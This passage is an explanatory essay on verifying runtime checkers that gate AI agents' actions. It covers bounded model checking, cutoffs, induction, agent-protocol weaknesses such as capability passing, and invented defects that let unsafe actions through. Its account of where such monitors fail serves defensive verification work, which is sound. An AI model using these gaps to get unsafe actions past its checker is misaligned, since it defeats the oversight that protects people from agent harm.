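# Can a small, fast runtime checker be trusted when only the system around it has been verified, and only within bounds?

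## The runtime checker and the system it guards

A runtime checker is a program that inspects every action an AI agent proposes and lets the action take effect only if it meets a stated safety rule. Some designs for safe AI agents rely almost entirely on such a checker. Nobody can yet verify a large neural network as a whole, but a checker may be only a few dozen lines long, and if those lines are correct, the network can make mistakes without causing harm. In several published designs, the designers have verified a small, finite-state model of the *guarded system* (the agents, their environment and the checker together) but have supplied no machine-checked proof of the checker's own code. Does that verification give us good reason to trust the checker?

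The *proposer* is the program that suggests actions. The design does not assume that it is correct or well-intentioned, so it may be a learned policy, a buggy planner or an adversary. With each action, the proposer sends a *certificate*, data that lets the checker confirm a claim about the action without searching for the evidence itself. The *specification* states exactly what counts as safe, often as a list of *invariants*, conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. The checker reads the current state, the action and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the action. Every action must pass the checker before it takes effect, a requirement security engineers call *complete mediation*. If the proposer can reach the motors by another route, even a correct checker cannot stop the unsafe actions it sends that way.

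The arrangement makes sense only if checking an action takes much less work than finding one, which is often the case. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand can take many trial divisions, while checking that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes one multiplication. The same is true of planning. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps faces 10^20 possible plans, and it may have to search a great many of them to find one that avoids every hazard. Checking a single plan for hazards means following it through only twenty steps.

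Certificates can also support claims that nobody could check by following one run at a time. The standard example is the Lyapunov function, which Ammann takes as a model for certificates in general in *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of a British research programme. Suppose an engineer wants to know that a machine will settle to rest from any starting point in some region, but there are too many starting points to simulate. A Lyapunov function *V* gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step: *V*(next state) < *V*(current state). Under mild technical conditions, the existence of such a *V* implies that the machine settles. Finding one can be very hard, and Ammann wants to leave the search to AI systems. Once somebody has a candidate, they still have to confirm the inequality for every state in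 the region, but they only have to reason one step ahead.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

Write *s* for the current state, *a* for an action, *c* for a certificate, and next(*s*, *a*) for the state that results. A checker is *sound* if it accepts nothing that breaks the specification:

> for all *s*, *a* and *c*: if the checker accepts (*s*, *a*, *c*), then next(*s*, *a*) is safe.

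It is *complete* if it accepts everything that meets the specification:

> for all *s* and *a*: if next(*s*, *a*) is safe, then the checker accepts (*s*, *a*, *c*) when *c* is truthful.

Safety requires only soundness, but a checker that rejects every action is sound and still useless. Completeness alone is not enough either, because a checker that accepts every action is complete. Designers therefore want both properties.

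If the checker is sound at each step, then by induction the system always stays safe. It starts in a safe state, every accepted action leads from a safe state to another safe state, and a rejected action changes nothing. The induction requires soundness at every state the system can reach, for every action and certificate that might arrive there, so checking soundness on a sample is not enough. It also assumes that the checker receives the true current state and that next(*s*, *a*) correctly predicts the actual next state.

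Assumptions of this kind are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that is assumed correct without proof and must be correct for the guarantee to hold. If a programmer writes the checker in Python, for example, the trusted base includes the Python interpreter. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it, not that it deserves confidence.

A proof can move a component out of the trusted base, provided the proof has been checked. People make mistakes in long, tedious proofs, and nearly all proofs about programs are long and tedious. In a *machine-checked proof*, every step has been checked by a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), or by an automated program verifier. For example, Lean can confirm that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers, while a test can try only finitely many.

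### From reference monitors to gatekeepers

The idea of a small program that allows or blocks every action is more than fifty years old. In 1972 James Anderson, in a computer security study for the US Air Force, described the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to access data. Anderson required that it resist tampering, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly, since the assurance was to come from that examination.

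George Necula and Peter Lee added the certificate in 1996, with *proof-carrying code*. Their example was a packet filter, a routine that an application gives to the operating system's kernel to pick out the network packets it wants. The routine runs inside the kernel, where a malicious one could overwrite the kernel's data. Known remedies, such as interpreting the filter or inserting a check before each memory access, slowed down code that has to run for every packet. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the kernel publishes a policy, for example that a filter may access only the packet and its own scratch memory. The filter's supplier uses a theorem prover to show that the machine code obeys the policy, and attaches the proof. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, then runs the code at full speed with no further checks. If an attacker alters the code, either the proof no longer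 fits and the kernel refuses to run it, or the proof still fits and the altered code still obeys the policy.

In that scheme, the certificate supplies the proof, which the kernel could hardly find on its own. The scheme also certifies a whole program before it runs, whereas a runtime checker evaluates actions one at a time.

The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, extended this approach to AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) objected that current safety evaluations test a model on a finite set of questions, and that good results give very little confidence about questions outside the set. Users can also call a deployed model in complex, nested ways that no evaluator tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee, even if only a probabilistic one, that covers an infinite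 set of starting conditions.

In Dalrymple's *gatekeeper*, frontier models were to do the work of the proof. Some would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which humans could audit, and write a safety specification based on it. Others would search for proofs that a controller keeps the probability of harm below a stated bound, and issue those proofs as certificates. A training process would turn a powerful model into a controller simple enough for such proofs to succeed. Dalrymple uses "gatekeeper" for this whole workflow, including the checker, while other writers use it for the checker alone. His certificates concern a controller's behavior in deployment more than any single action, and they were to be checkable by "a proof-checker that is itself formally verified".

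The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. A dedicated team for the machine-learning part of the workflow no longer seemed worth much, since many of the abilities it would have built were likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18m earmarked for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in her revised thesis of May 2026: timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available.

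The programme's remaining work has £59m in funding and is due to end in late 2027. It aims to build open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and models. The first focus is cybersecurity, and ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include the containment of AI agents. Runtime checking still has a smaller role. Ammann mentions, as one possible application, a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose joint behaviour has been certified. The programme that gave the gatekeeper its name therefore no longer depends on the gatekeeper being widely adopted, and has turned to proofs about ordinary code, which are the kind a checker needs.

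### The warehouse checker

In Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust*, Fabio Rovai presents an independent, self-initiated study of a "reference gatekeeper" for systems with several agents. The gatekeeper is a checker small enough to follow in full. Tesseract Academy sells services in AI governance and in ontology engineering, the design of formal vocabularies for data.

In a toy warehouse, two robots move on a 3x3 grid and draw on a shared battery. One of the nine cells is a hazard that does irreversible harm. The specification has three invariants: the robots never share a cell, neither robot enters the hazard, and the battery never goes below zero. A proposer suggests a joint action and supplies a certificate with the state it claims will result and its claim that this state is safe. The checker then goes through three steps.

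1. It computes the next state for itself, from the current state and the proposed joint action.
2. It compares this computed state with the state in the certificate, and rejects the action if they differ.
3. It tests the computed state against the three invariants, and rejects the action if any of them fails. Otherwise it dispatches the action to the robots.

Suppose one robot is in the top left corner and the other is in the cell to its right, and the proposer suggests that the first move right while the second stays still. The checker computes a state with both robots in the same cell. If the certificate describes a different, harmless state, the action fails the comparison. If the certificate describes the collision but labels it safe, the action passes the comparison and then fails the first invariant.

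The certificate contributes little to safety in this design. Without the comparison, the checker would still reject every unsafe action, because it tests the invariants on a state that it has computed itself. The comparison is still useful for exposing a proposer that is mistaken or dishonest about outcomes. The warehouse is also a weak test of the claim that checking an action takes less computation than finding one. Tesseract Academy counts 1,176 transitions from 96 states, or about a dozen joint actions per state, so a program could try them all.

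The invariants also apply only to individual states, not to the moves between them. If two robots in neighbouring cells trade places, they share no cell before or after the move, but on a real warehouse floor they would collide. The three invariants would not catch such a swap, so whether the model allows it depends on the rule that computes the next state.

Rovai's program verifies the arrangement by enumerating every state the system can reach and every action available there, and confirming that the checker accepts an action exactly when the resulting state is safe. He reports 96 reachable states and 1,176 transitions, where a transition is one action taken in one state. In his results, the checker blocked all 672 transitions that lead to an unsafe state and admitted all 504 that lead to a safe one. It also blocked all 672 when an adversarial proposer claimed they were safe, as expected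 from its design, because the checker ignores unsupported claims of safety. Rovai reports that the trusted core is 31 lines long and that one check takes 0.36 microseconds.

Rovai adds that without the checker 672 of 1,176 transitions (57.1%) would end in an unsafe state, and he takes this as evidence that the checker makes a real difference to safety. But the percentage gives every possible action equal weight, so it roughly describes a proposer that chooses actions at random. A moderately competent planner would presumably reach unsafe states much less often, even without the checker.

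He also ran the gate on Island Navigation, a DeepMind benchmark in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. Across the 21 reachable cells, the gate blocked all 10 moves into water and allowed the other 74. He then tested it on his own reimplementation of Commons Harvest, a game from the Melting Pot suite in which apples never regrow in a patch that players have stripped bare. On a small instance, the gate blocked all 447 harvests that would have killed a patch and allowed all 1,857 safe ones. In a longer simulation, four greedy agents killed all 36 cells within 200 steps without the gate and none with it.

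Tesseract Academy describes one unchanged 31-line core guarding three different systems. This is hard to accept as stated, because the code must contain a rule about water, a rule about apple patches, and the rules that compute the next state in each world. If these rules are outside the 31 lines, the trusted base is larger than 31 lines.

The exhaustive test produced its perfect scores by comparing the checker's decision on each of the 1,176 transitions with the right answer, or *reference verdict*. Rovai does not explain how his program computes these verdicts. He refers readers to a repository for the full method and code, but no public copy of it has been found. If the test program calls the same functions as the checker to compute the next state and judge its safety, a mistake in one of those functions affects both the decision and the reference verdict, and the scores stay perfect.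 According to Tesseract Academy's *Safe AI*, an index of the firm's research, every headline figure in its 51 open studies is computed in at least two independent ways. That would partly address the problem, but the gatekeeper is not among those studies.

The index also includes the claim that an action gate can be "verified rather than tested". Rovai advises putting the untrusted agent behind a small, fast gate so that "you verify the gate, not the agent". According to the caveat just below this advice, every guarantee is exhaustive over a bounded model, and larger systems would need symbolic model checking, which handles whole sets of states at once. The repository verifies the systems exhaustively but contains no machine-checked proof of the checker. Rovai leaves that proof to a separate runtime written in C, but *Tardygrada* (Rovai, 2026) describes tools for catching contradictions and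 tampered data and mentions no action gate of this kind.

The slogan conflicts with the caveat. Rovai verified a nine-cell warehouse with the gate inside it. The enumeration provides some evidence about the gate, because it ran the gate on every transition of the warehouse and found no wrong answers. But he did not prove the gate's own code correct for every input it might receive.

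## What bounded verification shows

Rovai limits his guarantees to a bounded model. Verification engineers use "bounded" for two kinds of limit. A *depth bound* limits how many steps of each run the verifier examines. An *instance bound* limits the size of the system, such as the number of agents or the number of cells in a grid. A violation can lie outside one limit and well inside the other, so it matters which limit a result depends on.

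### Limiting the length of runs

A *bounded model checker* works with three formulas. Init(*s*) is true of the starting states, T(*s*, *s*′) is true when the system can go from *s* to *s*′ in one step, and Safe(*s*) is true when *s* meets the specification. For a chosen depth *k*, the model checker asks a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, whether any states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ satisfy all of this:

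> Init(*s*₀) and T(*s*₀, *s*₁) and T(*s*₁, *s*₂) and … and T(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and (not Safe(*s*₀) or not Safe(*s*₁) or … or not Safe(*s*ₖ))

If the solver finds such states, the formula is *satisfiable*, and the states form a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If the solver shows that there are none, the formula is *unsatisfiable*, and no run reaches an unsafe state in its first *k* steps, though one might at step *k* + 1. This assumes that every state has a successor. The formula would otherwise leave out runs that get stuck before step *k*, so modellers let a stuck system remain in its current state.

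Suppose an agent has a budget of $12, each of its actions is a $1 purchase, and the specification requires that the balance never fall below zero. The programmer forgot to make the checker test the balance, so it accepts every purchase. After twelve purchases the balance is zero, which is still safe, but the thirteenth takes it to −$1. With *k* = 12 the formula is unsatisfiable, and with *k* = 13 the solver returns a run of thirteen purchases.

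A published test of a runtime monitor nearly had the same gap. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares the monitor's decisions with those of an independent evaluator on all 1,554 histories of up to four events, drawn from six kinds of event. The monitor and the evaluator agreed on all 5,910 decisions. But the policy permits a repair only if its approval is at most six steps old, and four events are too few for an approval to exceed that limit. The paper therefore adds 35 cases with longer delays, and it describes the enumeration as "not a proof for unbounded traces".

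Engineers cannot choose a very large *k*, because the formula grows with it. Daniel Kroening, one of the creators of CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, gave an example to Junges (2025), in *CBMC*. If a program adds two 32-bit numbers inside a loop, the formula needs a new copy of the adder circuit for each pass through the loop. In programs, the depth bound therefore usually applies to loops. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 verification tasks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found that 54% of them set loop bounds. Many also narrowed the result by restricting the inputs (63%) or replacing some functions with simpler models (31.2%).

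### Limiting the size of the system

With an instance bound, the engineer fixes the size of the system and a program searches its states. The program begins with the starting states, adds every state reachable from them in one step, and repeats until it finds no new states. If the system is finite, the search must end, and by then it has examined every reachable state. The result therefore covers runs of any length, including runs that never stop.

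The 96 states in the warehouse study cover two robots operating on nine cells for any length of time, but the result does not extend to a third robot or a larger grid.

Exhaustive enumeration would catch the fault in the budget checker because the search does not stop at step twelve. It can still miss a fault that requires more agents than the model includes. Suppose the specification allows at most two robots in a charging bay, but the checker accepts every request to enter. A model with two robots, each either inside or outside, has four states, all of them safe, so no run can break the rule, however long. Adding a third robot makes a violation possible after three entries. A bounded model checker with *k* = 3 would find this violation, but only if the model included the third robot.

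*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) takes the same approach to the coordination logic of a self-improving system. Its checker enumerates every reachable state of a small model. The paper also includes deliberately broken versions of the model and requires the checker to find a counterexample for each. This guards against a checker that always reports success, but it does not show that the model is large enough. The paper describes its result as exhaustive within its scope but "not an unbounded proof", and it leaves the learned components outside the model.

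### From a bounded result to an unbounded one

A bounded result proves something about all runs, or all sizes, only when combined with a further fact about the system. For a depth bound, that fact can be a *completeness threshold*, a depth such that if no violation appears up to it, none ever will. When the system is finite and the specification is an invariant, one such threshold is the number of steps in the shortest route to the most distant reachable state.

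If the budget checker is corrected to refuse purchases when the balance is zero, the balance can only take values from 12 down to 0. Twelve steps are enough to reach them all, so an unsatisfiable formula at *k* = 12 proves that the system is always safe. But the formula for the faulty checker was also unsatisfiable at *k* = 12, so the solver's output does not distinguish the two cases, and somebody has to establish separately how many steps are enough. Finding the smallest sufficient number can be as hard as verifying the system, but a rough upper limit is easy to find, because a system with *n* reachable states never needs more than *n* − 1 steps. For the warehouse, that limit is 95. CBMC can check whether a program's loop bound is high enough by adding an *unwinding assertion*, which fails if the loop could continue past the bound. If the assertion passes, the bound has excluded no executions.

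For an instance bound, the corresponding result is a *cutoff theorem*, which shows that a system is safe at every size if it is safe up to a certain size. The faulty charging bay has a cutoff of three. If a larger number of robots can break the rule, at least three of them are in the bay when they do. We can keep three of those and delete every other robot from the run. The shortened run is still possible, because the checker accepted each entry without looking at the other robots, and the three that remain still break the rule. The argument would need more work for a checker that counts the robots in the bay, because deleting robots could change its decisions.

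Cutoffs exist for some realistic designs too. In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved that, for rings of identical processes that pass a token around, checking a ring of at most five processes settles several kinds of property for rings of every size. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen had shown in 1986 that no general procedure can decide whether a family of systems is safe at all sizes. An engineer who relies on a cutoff has to prove one for their design.

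Induction offers another way past the depth bound. In *k-induction*, the verifier establishes two things:

1. In every run from a starting state, the first *k* states are safe.
2. Whenever *k* safe states follow one another by legal steps, every possible next state is safe, even if the system could never reach those states in practice.

Suppose both conditions hold and some run still reaches an unsafe state. By the first condition, the run's earliest unsafe state cannot be among its first *k* states. So *k* safe states come directly before it, and the second condition rules it out. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary induction. It finds the fault in the budget checker without a thirteen-step run, because a balance of zero is safe but the next purchase makes it negative.

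The second condition can fail even when the system is safe. Suppose each action costs $2 and the checker refuses a purchase only when the balance is exactly zero. An agent that starts with $12 makes six purchases and stops at zero, and its balance is never odd. But the solver may start from a balance of 1, which is safe, and the next purchase takes it to −1. Raising *k* does not help, because the solver can start from a larger odd number. The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that the balance is even and not negative. This condition holds at the start, every accepted purchase preserves it, and it implies the original rule. Such a condition is called an *inductive invariant*.

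Peter Schrammel, another of CBMC's developers, told Junges that bounded model checking "gives you a proof up to k" and is also the building block for unbounded proofs. The solver can check an invariant easily but must be given one, which can come from annotations in the code or from tools that try to infer it.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no system of checkable certificates can cover every safe program without also covering an unsafe one. The paper considers a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides whether they may run. One of the programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It passes every bounded test up to a million steps, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute since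 1742. The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, so it does not apply to a finite warehouse. If the specification concerns only the first *T* steps, a correct verdict is always possible, but for some programs the gatekeeper needs essentially all *T* steps to reach it.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers often have no threshold, cutoff or invariant, and rely instead on the *small-scope hypothesis*, the claim that most faults show up in some small instance, so checking all small instances will find most of them. Daniel Jackson, the computer scientist who led the design of the Alloy modelling language, gave it that name. Even the "large" scope in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) contains only integers from −3 to 3 and arrays of up to three elements.

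This is an empirical claim about the faults that programmers tend to make, and exceptions are easy to construct. If the charging bay had a hundred sockets, a violation would need at least 101 robots. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) presents the idea as a hope and adds that bounded checking cannot guarantee correctness for inputs beyond the bounds.

Small inputs are often enough to expose a bug, plausibly because a short routine does much the same thing throughout a data structure. A five-line routine that deletes an item from a linked list, for example, works in much the same way at every position. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) points out that it would be very strange for such a routine to work on every list up to size 1,007 and fail at 1,008. The paper also proves a cutoff for some C routines that walk through data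 structures, meaning that if any input causes a failure, a small one does. Its larger aim, a rule for recognising from a program's syntax that small inputs suffice, is still unfulfilled.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests programs that compute large arrays of numbers by checking one output position at a time. Of the 226 bugs found at this stage, 218 were exposed by the first position sampled. Two rare bugs took 32 and 1,289 samples to find, and a search through the positions in order had still not found them after 668 and 9,083 positions, respectively. So most of these bugs were visible at almost every position, but a few were much harder to find. The count includes only bugs that the tool found, so even rarer ones could be missing.

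The hypothesis looks least secure for rules that checkers of AI agents often enforce, such as budgets, quotas and expiry times. These rules change a system's behaviour at a particular number, and a bound below that number will miss the change. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a checker that takes an agent's past actions into account. In a test with 500 requests, the checker began to escalate requests after three actions and to deny them after eleven. A model of that workload limited to ten actions would contain no denials, so it could not reveal a fault in them. Fernandez reports a verification run with two agents and a ledger bound of 11, which found no violations in about 4.3 billion states. The hypothesis is also less reassuring against an adversary, who has no reason to prefer typical faults to rare ones.

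### Agent protocols and policy expressions

TLA+ is a language for describing a system by its states and the steps between them, and TLC is the program that checks such descriptions. Before TLC can run, the engineer must fix the number of agents, messages and so on. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied TLC to protocols that AI agents use to call tools and delegate work, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A). Their models had two or three agents and two capabilities, which are permissions that one agent can pass to another. In one attack they consider, an A2A agent that has received a capability passes it on to a third agent, which cannot happen in a model with only two agents. Zheng and Zhang warn that even if TLC finds no violation within the bounds, larger instances may still contain one.

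Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. They limited TLC to twelve operations as well as to small instances, so their results have both kinds of bound. Their MCP model has three sessions, three tools and eight messages. TLC checked each invariant separately and returned a shortest run that breaks it, if there was one. They report 35 weaknesses in the specifications of five protocols, 12 of which they confirmed by testing real software. They also modelled eight pairings, in which either two different protocols or two copies of the same one work together, and found violations of 30 out of 43 security requirements.

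Zheng and colleagues defend the small sizes by saying that larger ones are "not needed to witness these findings". That is a good defence for the 30 violations, because a counterexample with three tools is still real if a fourth is added. A counterexample can still be an artefact of an inaccurate model, which is why they also test real software. The defence does not cover the other 13 requirements, which passed but may fail at the thirteenth operation or with one more agent. The researchers call TLC a "bounded counterexample generator" and state that their results are not proofs for unbounded systems. A designer who wants to trust a checker relies on the passes, and so is in a weaker position than the researchers.

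Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a blog post of 18 August, introduces a newer tool that examines the rules themselves. The tool verifies policies written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for rules such as which requests to admit, by translating them into logic and passing them to the Z3 theorem prover. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port above 1024 or a port no higher than 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. Z3 handles all the integers at once, so the verifier does not have to try the ports one by one.

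For nested data, such as lists that contain lists, the verifier uses bounded model checking with a user-set depth limit. Google explains that this prevents endless loops in the solver and lets users control how much computation it uses. In the same post, Google also promises "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs", but does not explain what a verified result means for data nested more deeply than the limit. The promise is reasonable for rules about ports and yes-or-no conditions, but for deeply nested structures, a user would need to know whether anything establishes that the chosen depth is enough.

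### Errors in code already called verified

A larger bound would not have helped with most of the errors found in the best-documented re-examination of bounded proofs. In 2020 Chong and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) described using CBMC on several C libraries. For each function they wrote a *unit proof*, a short program that creates arbitrary inputs within stated limits, calls the function and asserts what should be true afterwards. Priya, Zhou and colleagues then spent a year moving the proofs for one library, aws-c-common, to other tools, as they describe in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021). They moved all 169 to the bounded model checker SeaHorn and 153 to KLEE, which explores a program's paths using symbols instead of concrete inputs.

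Priya and colleagues reported no new bugs in the library, but they found several in the specifications. One definition accepted a byte buffer with no memory behind it even when its recorded capacity was above zero. They found this error, which had been in the code for at least two years, when they changed their model so that requests for memory could fail. After their report, AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many related problems. In another proof, a condition used "and" instead of "or", so it could never be true and the assertions that depended on it never ran. CBMC's coverage report had shown the gap, but apparently nobody noticed.

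In one case, a limit on the inputs had hidden the error. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. To save time, the original proof allowed the first number to be only zero or the largest possible value. Its assertion mistakenly tested whether the *sum* was too large, which made no difference for those two values but does for others. For example, 2³² times 2³² is too large for 64 bits, but 2³² plus 2³² fits. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction, and it found a counterexample.

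The repair arguably introduced another problem. When AWS compiles the library for CBMC, it replaces the multiplication function with a call to CBMC's own overflow test, and the corrected assertion calls the same test. The proof therefore checks none of the multiplication code that the library actually runs. A similar objection would apply to Rovai's reference verdicts if they shared functions with his checker.

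The claim of no new bugs also needs qualifying. Priya and colleagues found that a function that tests whether memory contains only zeros breaks a rule of the C language, and so can return the wrong answer. CBMC had never checked that code, because AWS substitutes a different version when it runs the proofs. The researchers did not know whether the fault affects the library in production.

Priya and colleagues also removed a bound. The original linked-list proofs built complete lists up to a maximum length. For a function that should touch only the first item, they built just that item and let its pointer to the next item hold a possibly invalid address. If the function followed the pointer, the model checker would report a memory error. It reported none, so the result holds for lists of any length, and the proof also ran faster.

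Researchers are still finding faulty specifications. Kolyakov and colleagues found them in 35 of the proof programs they sampled, across ten projects. A language model flagged suspicious specifications and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the true number may be higher.

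## Why a verified system does not show that its checker is correct

Most of the errors in the AWS proofs were mistakes in what the engineers had asked their tools to prove. Suppose instead that a system verification contains no such mistakes. The specification is right, the model is accurate and the search is exhaustive. The engineer has then established a claim about the guarded system:

> **System claim.** In model *M*, for every reachable state *s* and every action *a* available in *s*, if the checker accepts *a*, then next(*s*, *a*) is safe.

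Anyone who wants to put the checker in front of a real agent would like to have a claim about the checker itself:

> **Checker claim.** For every state *s*, action *a* and certificate *c* that the deployed code could receive, if the code accepts (*s*, *a*, *c*), then next(*s*, *a*) is safe.

The system claim and the checker claim are easy to confuse because both say that whatever the checker accepts is safe. But the system claim covers only the states that *M* can reach, while the checker claim covers any input that might arrive. The "checker" in the system claim may also be a formula in a modelling language, whereas in the checker claim it is the program on the machine. To get from the first claim to the second, an engineer has to extend the result from reachable states to all inputs, from one size to all sizes, from the model to the code, and from the tested version to the deployed version.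 Each of these extensions can fail even if the other three succeed.

### Where the inference can fail

A search that begins in a legal state and takes only legal steps never produces a malformed input, but a deployed checker might receive one, such as a position off the map, a negative quantity, or an action its programmer did not know about. It also receives certificates, which the proposer can fill with anything. That matters little for Rovai's checker, which checks safety itself. But a checker that relies on its certificates, like the kernel in proof-carrying code, has to reject every possible false proof, and a list of reachable states does not include those proofs.

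Extending a result to all sizes takes a cutoff theorem or an inductive proof. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes an enforcement architecture for AI agents, has neither. Its model contains a single agent variable, which the paper justifies by the small-scope hypothesis. The model also omits concurrent actions by several agents, so checking it could not have revealed a fault that takes two agents to trigger. The paper leaves an inductive proof to future work, estimated at several months.

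The gap between a verified model and its code is an old problem. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how AWS engineers began using TLA+. Its model checker found a bug in the design of DynamoDB, a database, that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and the shortest run that triggered it had 35 steps. But engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone knew that the code implemented the verified design, and the reply was "The answer is that we don't". Newcombe and his colleagues still thought the work worthwhile, because a coding mistake is very unlikely to cancel out a design mistake. That is a good reason to get the design right first, but it gives no assurance about the code.

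Several recent projects for AI agents try to close this gap with tests. Fernandez claims "end-to-end verifiability" for the Agent Control Protocol on the grounds that its test cases come from the invariants in the TLA+ model. A test program runs the reference implementation on these cases. The checker does not use the model when it admits an action, so the link between the model and the code is only as strong as the choice of cases. Zheng and Zhang export TLC's counterexamples and replay them against live software. This works well for failures, because a replay that breaks the real software shows that the fault is real. But when an invariant holds in the model, TLC produces no counterexample to replay.

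*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which a specification proved in Rocq and an agent runtime written in Elixir agreed on more than 70,000 random inputs. This is weaker evidence than exists for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code implements the specification. The paper nevertheless likens its method to seL4's and calls it the strongest standard in the field. It has a better argument in another part of its design, where a tool generates the decision-making component directly from the Rocq source.

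An engineer can also generate the model from a description that is closer to the code. *AutoTam* (2026) takes detailed descriptions of what each party in a protocol does, including how it parses and serialises messages, and translates them into input for Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. Tamarin verified the generated model of a Diffie–Hellman key exchange in under five seconds, but needed a hand-written lemma to verify the model of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks. A generated model is less likely to omit a parsing step than one written from memory, but the result also depends on the translation being correct.

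Even a perfect match between model and code applies to only one version of the code. Rovai ran his enumeration on a Python program, which gave 1,176 correct verdicts, but Tesseract Academy intends to use a C version in production. Engineers at AWS met this problem in their authorization engine, which they had to keep improving without disturbing existing customers. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, they wrote a formal specification and proved that the code implements it. Engineers can repeat such a proof for each new version, whereas verdicts from an old version provide little evidence about a new one.

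### When enumeration amounts to a proof

Tesseract Academy has a good reply to much of this, which is that Rovai's enumeration is "not a passing test suite". A test suite samples the possible inputs, while Rovai's program went through every transition in the model. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same input, and somebody has run it on every input in a finite set and found each verdict correct, then those runs prove by cases that the checker is correct on that set.

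The reply also deals with many of the inputs that the enumeration left out, which makes it stronger. A checker that is right in every reachable state keeps the system within the safe states that the search has covered, so states outside that set never arise. If a warehouse behaved exactly like the model and ran the same checker, its robots would be as safe as if somebody had proved the checker claim in full.

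This argument holds only if the enumeration runs the same code that will later guard the warehouse, not a hand-written model of the checker or a Python version of a C program.

It also requires that the checker have no hidden state, meaning no data kept between calls that could change a verdict. Suppose a programmer speeds up the checker by storing past verdicts under the robots' positions and proposed moves, but forgets to include the battery level. A test program that starts a fresh checker for each transition never reuses a stored verdict, so it gets only correct ones. In the warehouse, the checker runs all day. It accepts a move while the battery is full, stores that verdict, and returns it for the same positions and move when the battery is empty.

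Finally, the reference verdicts must come from a source other than the checker. Call the checker's next-state function *f* and its safety test *S*. Given a truthful certificate, the checker accepts action *a* in state *s* exactly when *S*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) is true. If the test program also uses *S*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) as the reference verdict, it compares an expression with itself. Rovai's 672 blocked transitions show that his functions do not approve everything, but a subtler error in *f* could go undetected.

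An error in the next-state function can also keep the search from reaching part of the warehouse. If *f* treats "move down" as "stay still", robots that start in the top row never leave it. The program then reports that it has examined every reachable state, although the search never covered the other two rows.

Writing the reference separately is a large improvement, but separate programs can still contain the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two programmers can misread the same sentence in the specification or find the same case difficult.

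A system and its checker can also rely on the same false assumption about the outside world. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examines a payment protocol, partly with an emulator that stands in for the real payment service. A run in a production sandbox revealed a mismatch between the code and reality that the emulator could not detect. Like *f*, an emulator predicts what will happen after an action. If it makes the same wrong prediction as the code, running the code against it will not reveal the error.

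### Five defects in a warehouse checker

The following defects are invented, but each is an ordinary programming mistake. In these examples, an engineer repeats Rovai's enumeration on a Python checker for two robots, and the certificates are truthful.

A programmer might type −1 as the battery limit when the checker should reject any move that takes the battery below 0. When the search reaches a state with an empty battery, the checker accepts a move that takes it to −1. A separately written reference classifies the move as unsafe, so the engineer sees the mismatch. This works only if the battery can run out in the model. If the test program reuses the checker's safety test, it also accepts the move, and the defect goes unnoticed.

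The checker's collision test is incomplete because it compares only the positions of robots 1 and 2. This is correct for two robots, so the enumeration finds no error. When the warehouse adds a third robot, the checker will let it drive into either of the first two.

Python integers can be negative, and the Python checker correctly rejects a battery level of −1. A programmer then rewrites the checker in C and stores the level as an unsigned 32-bit integer, a type with no negative values. Subtracting 1 from 0 now gives 4,294,967,295, which passes the test for being at least zero. The certificate doesn't catch the error, because a correctly reported −1 becomes the same number when the program stores it in that type. Enumerating the Python version cannot reveal this error.

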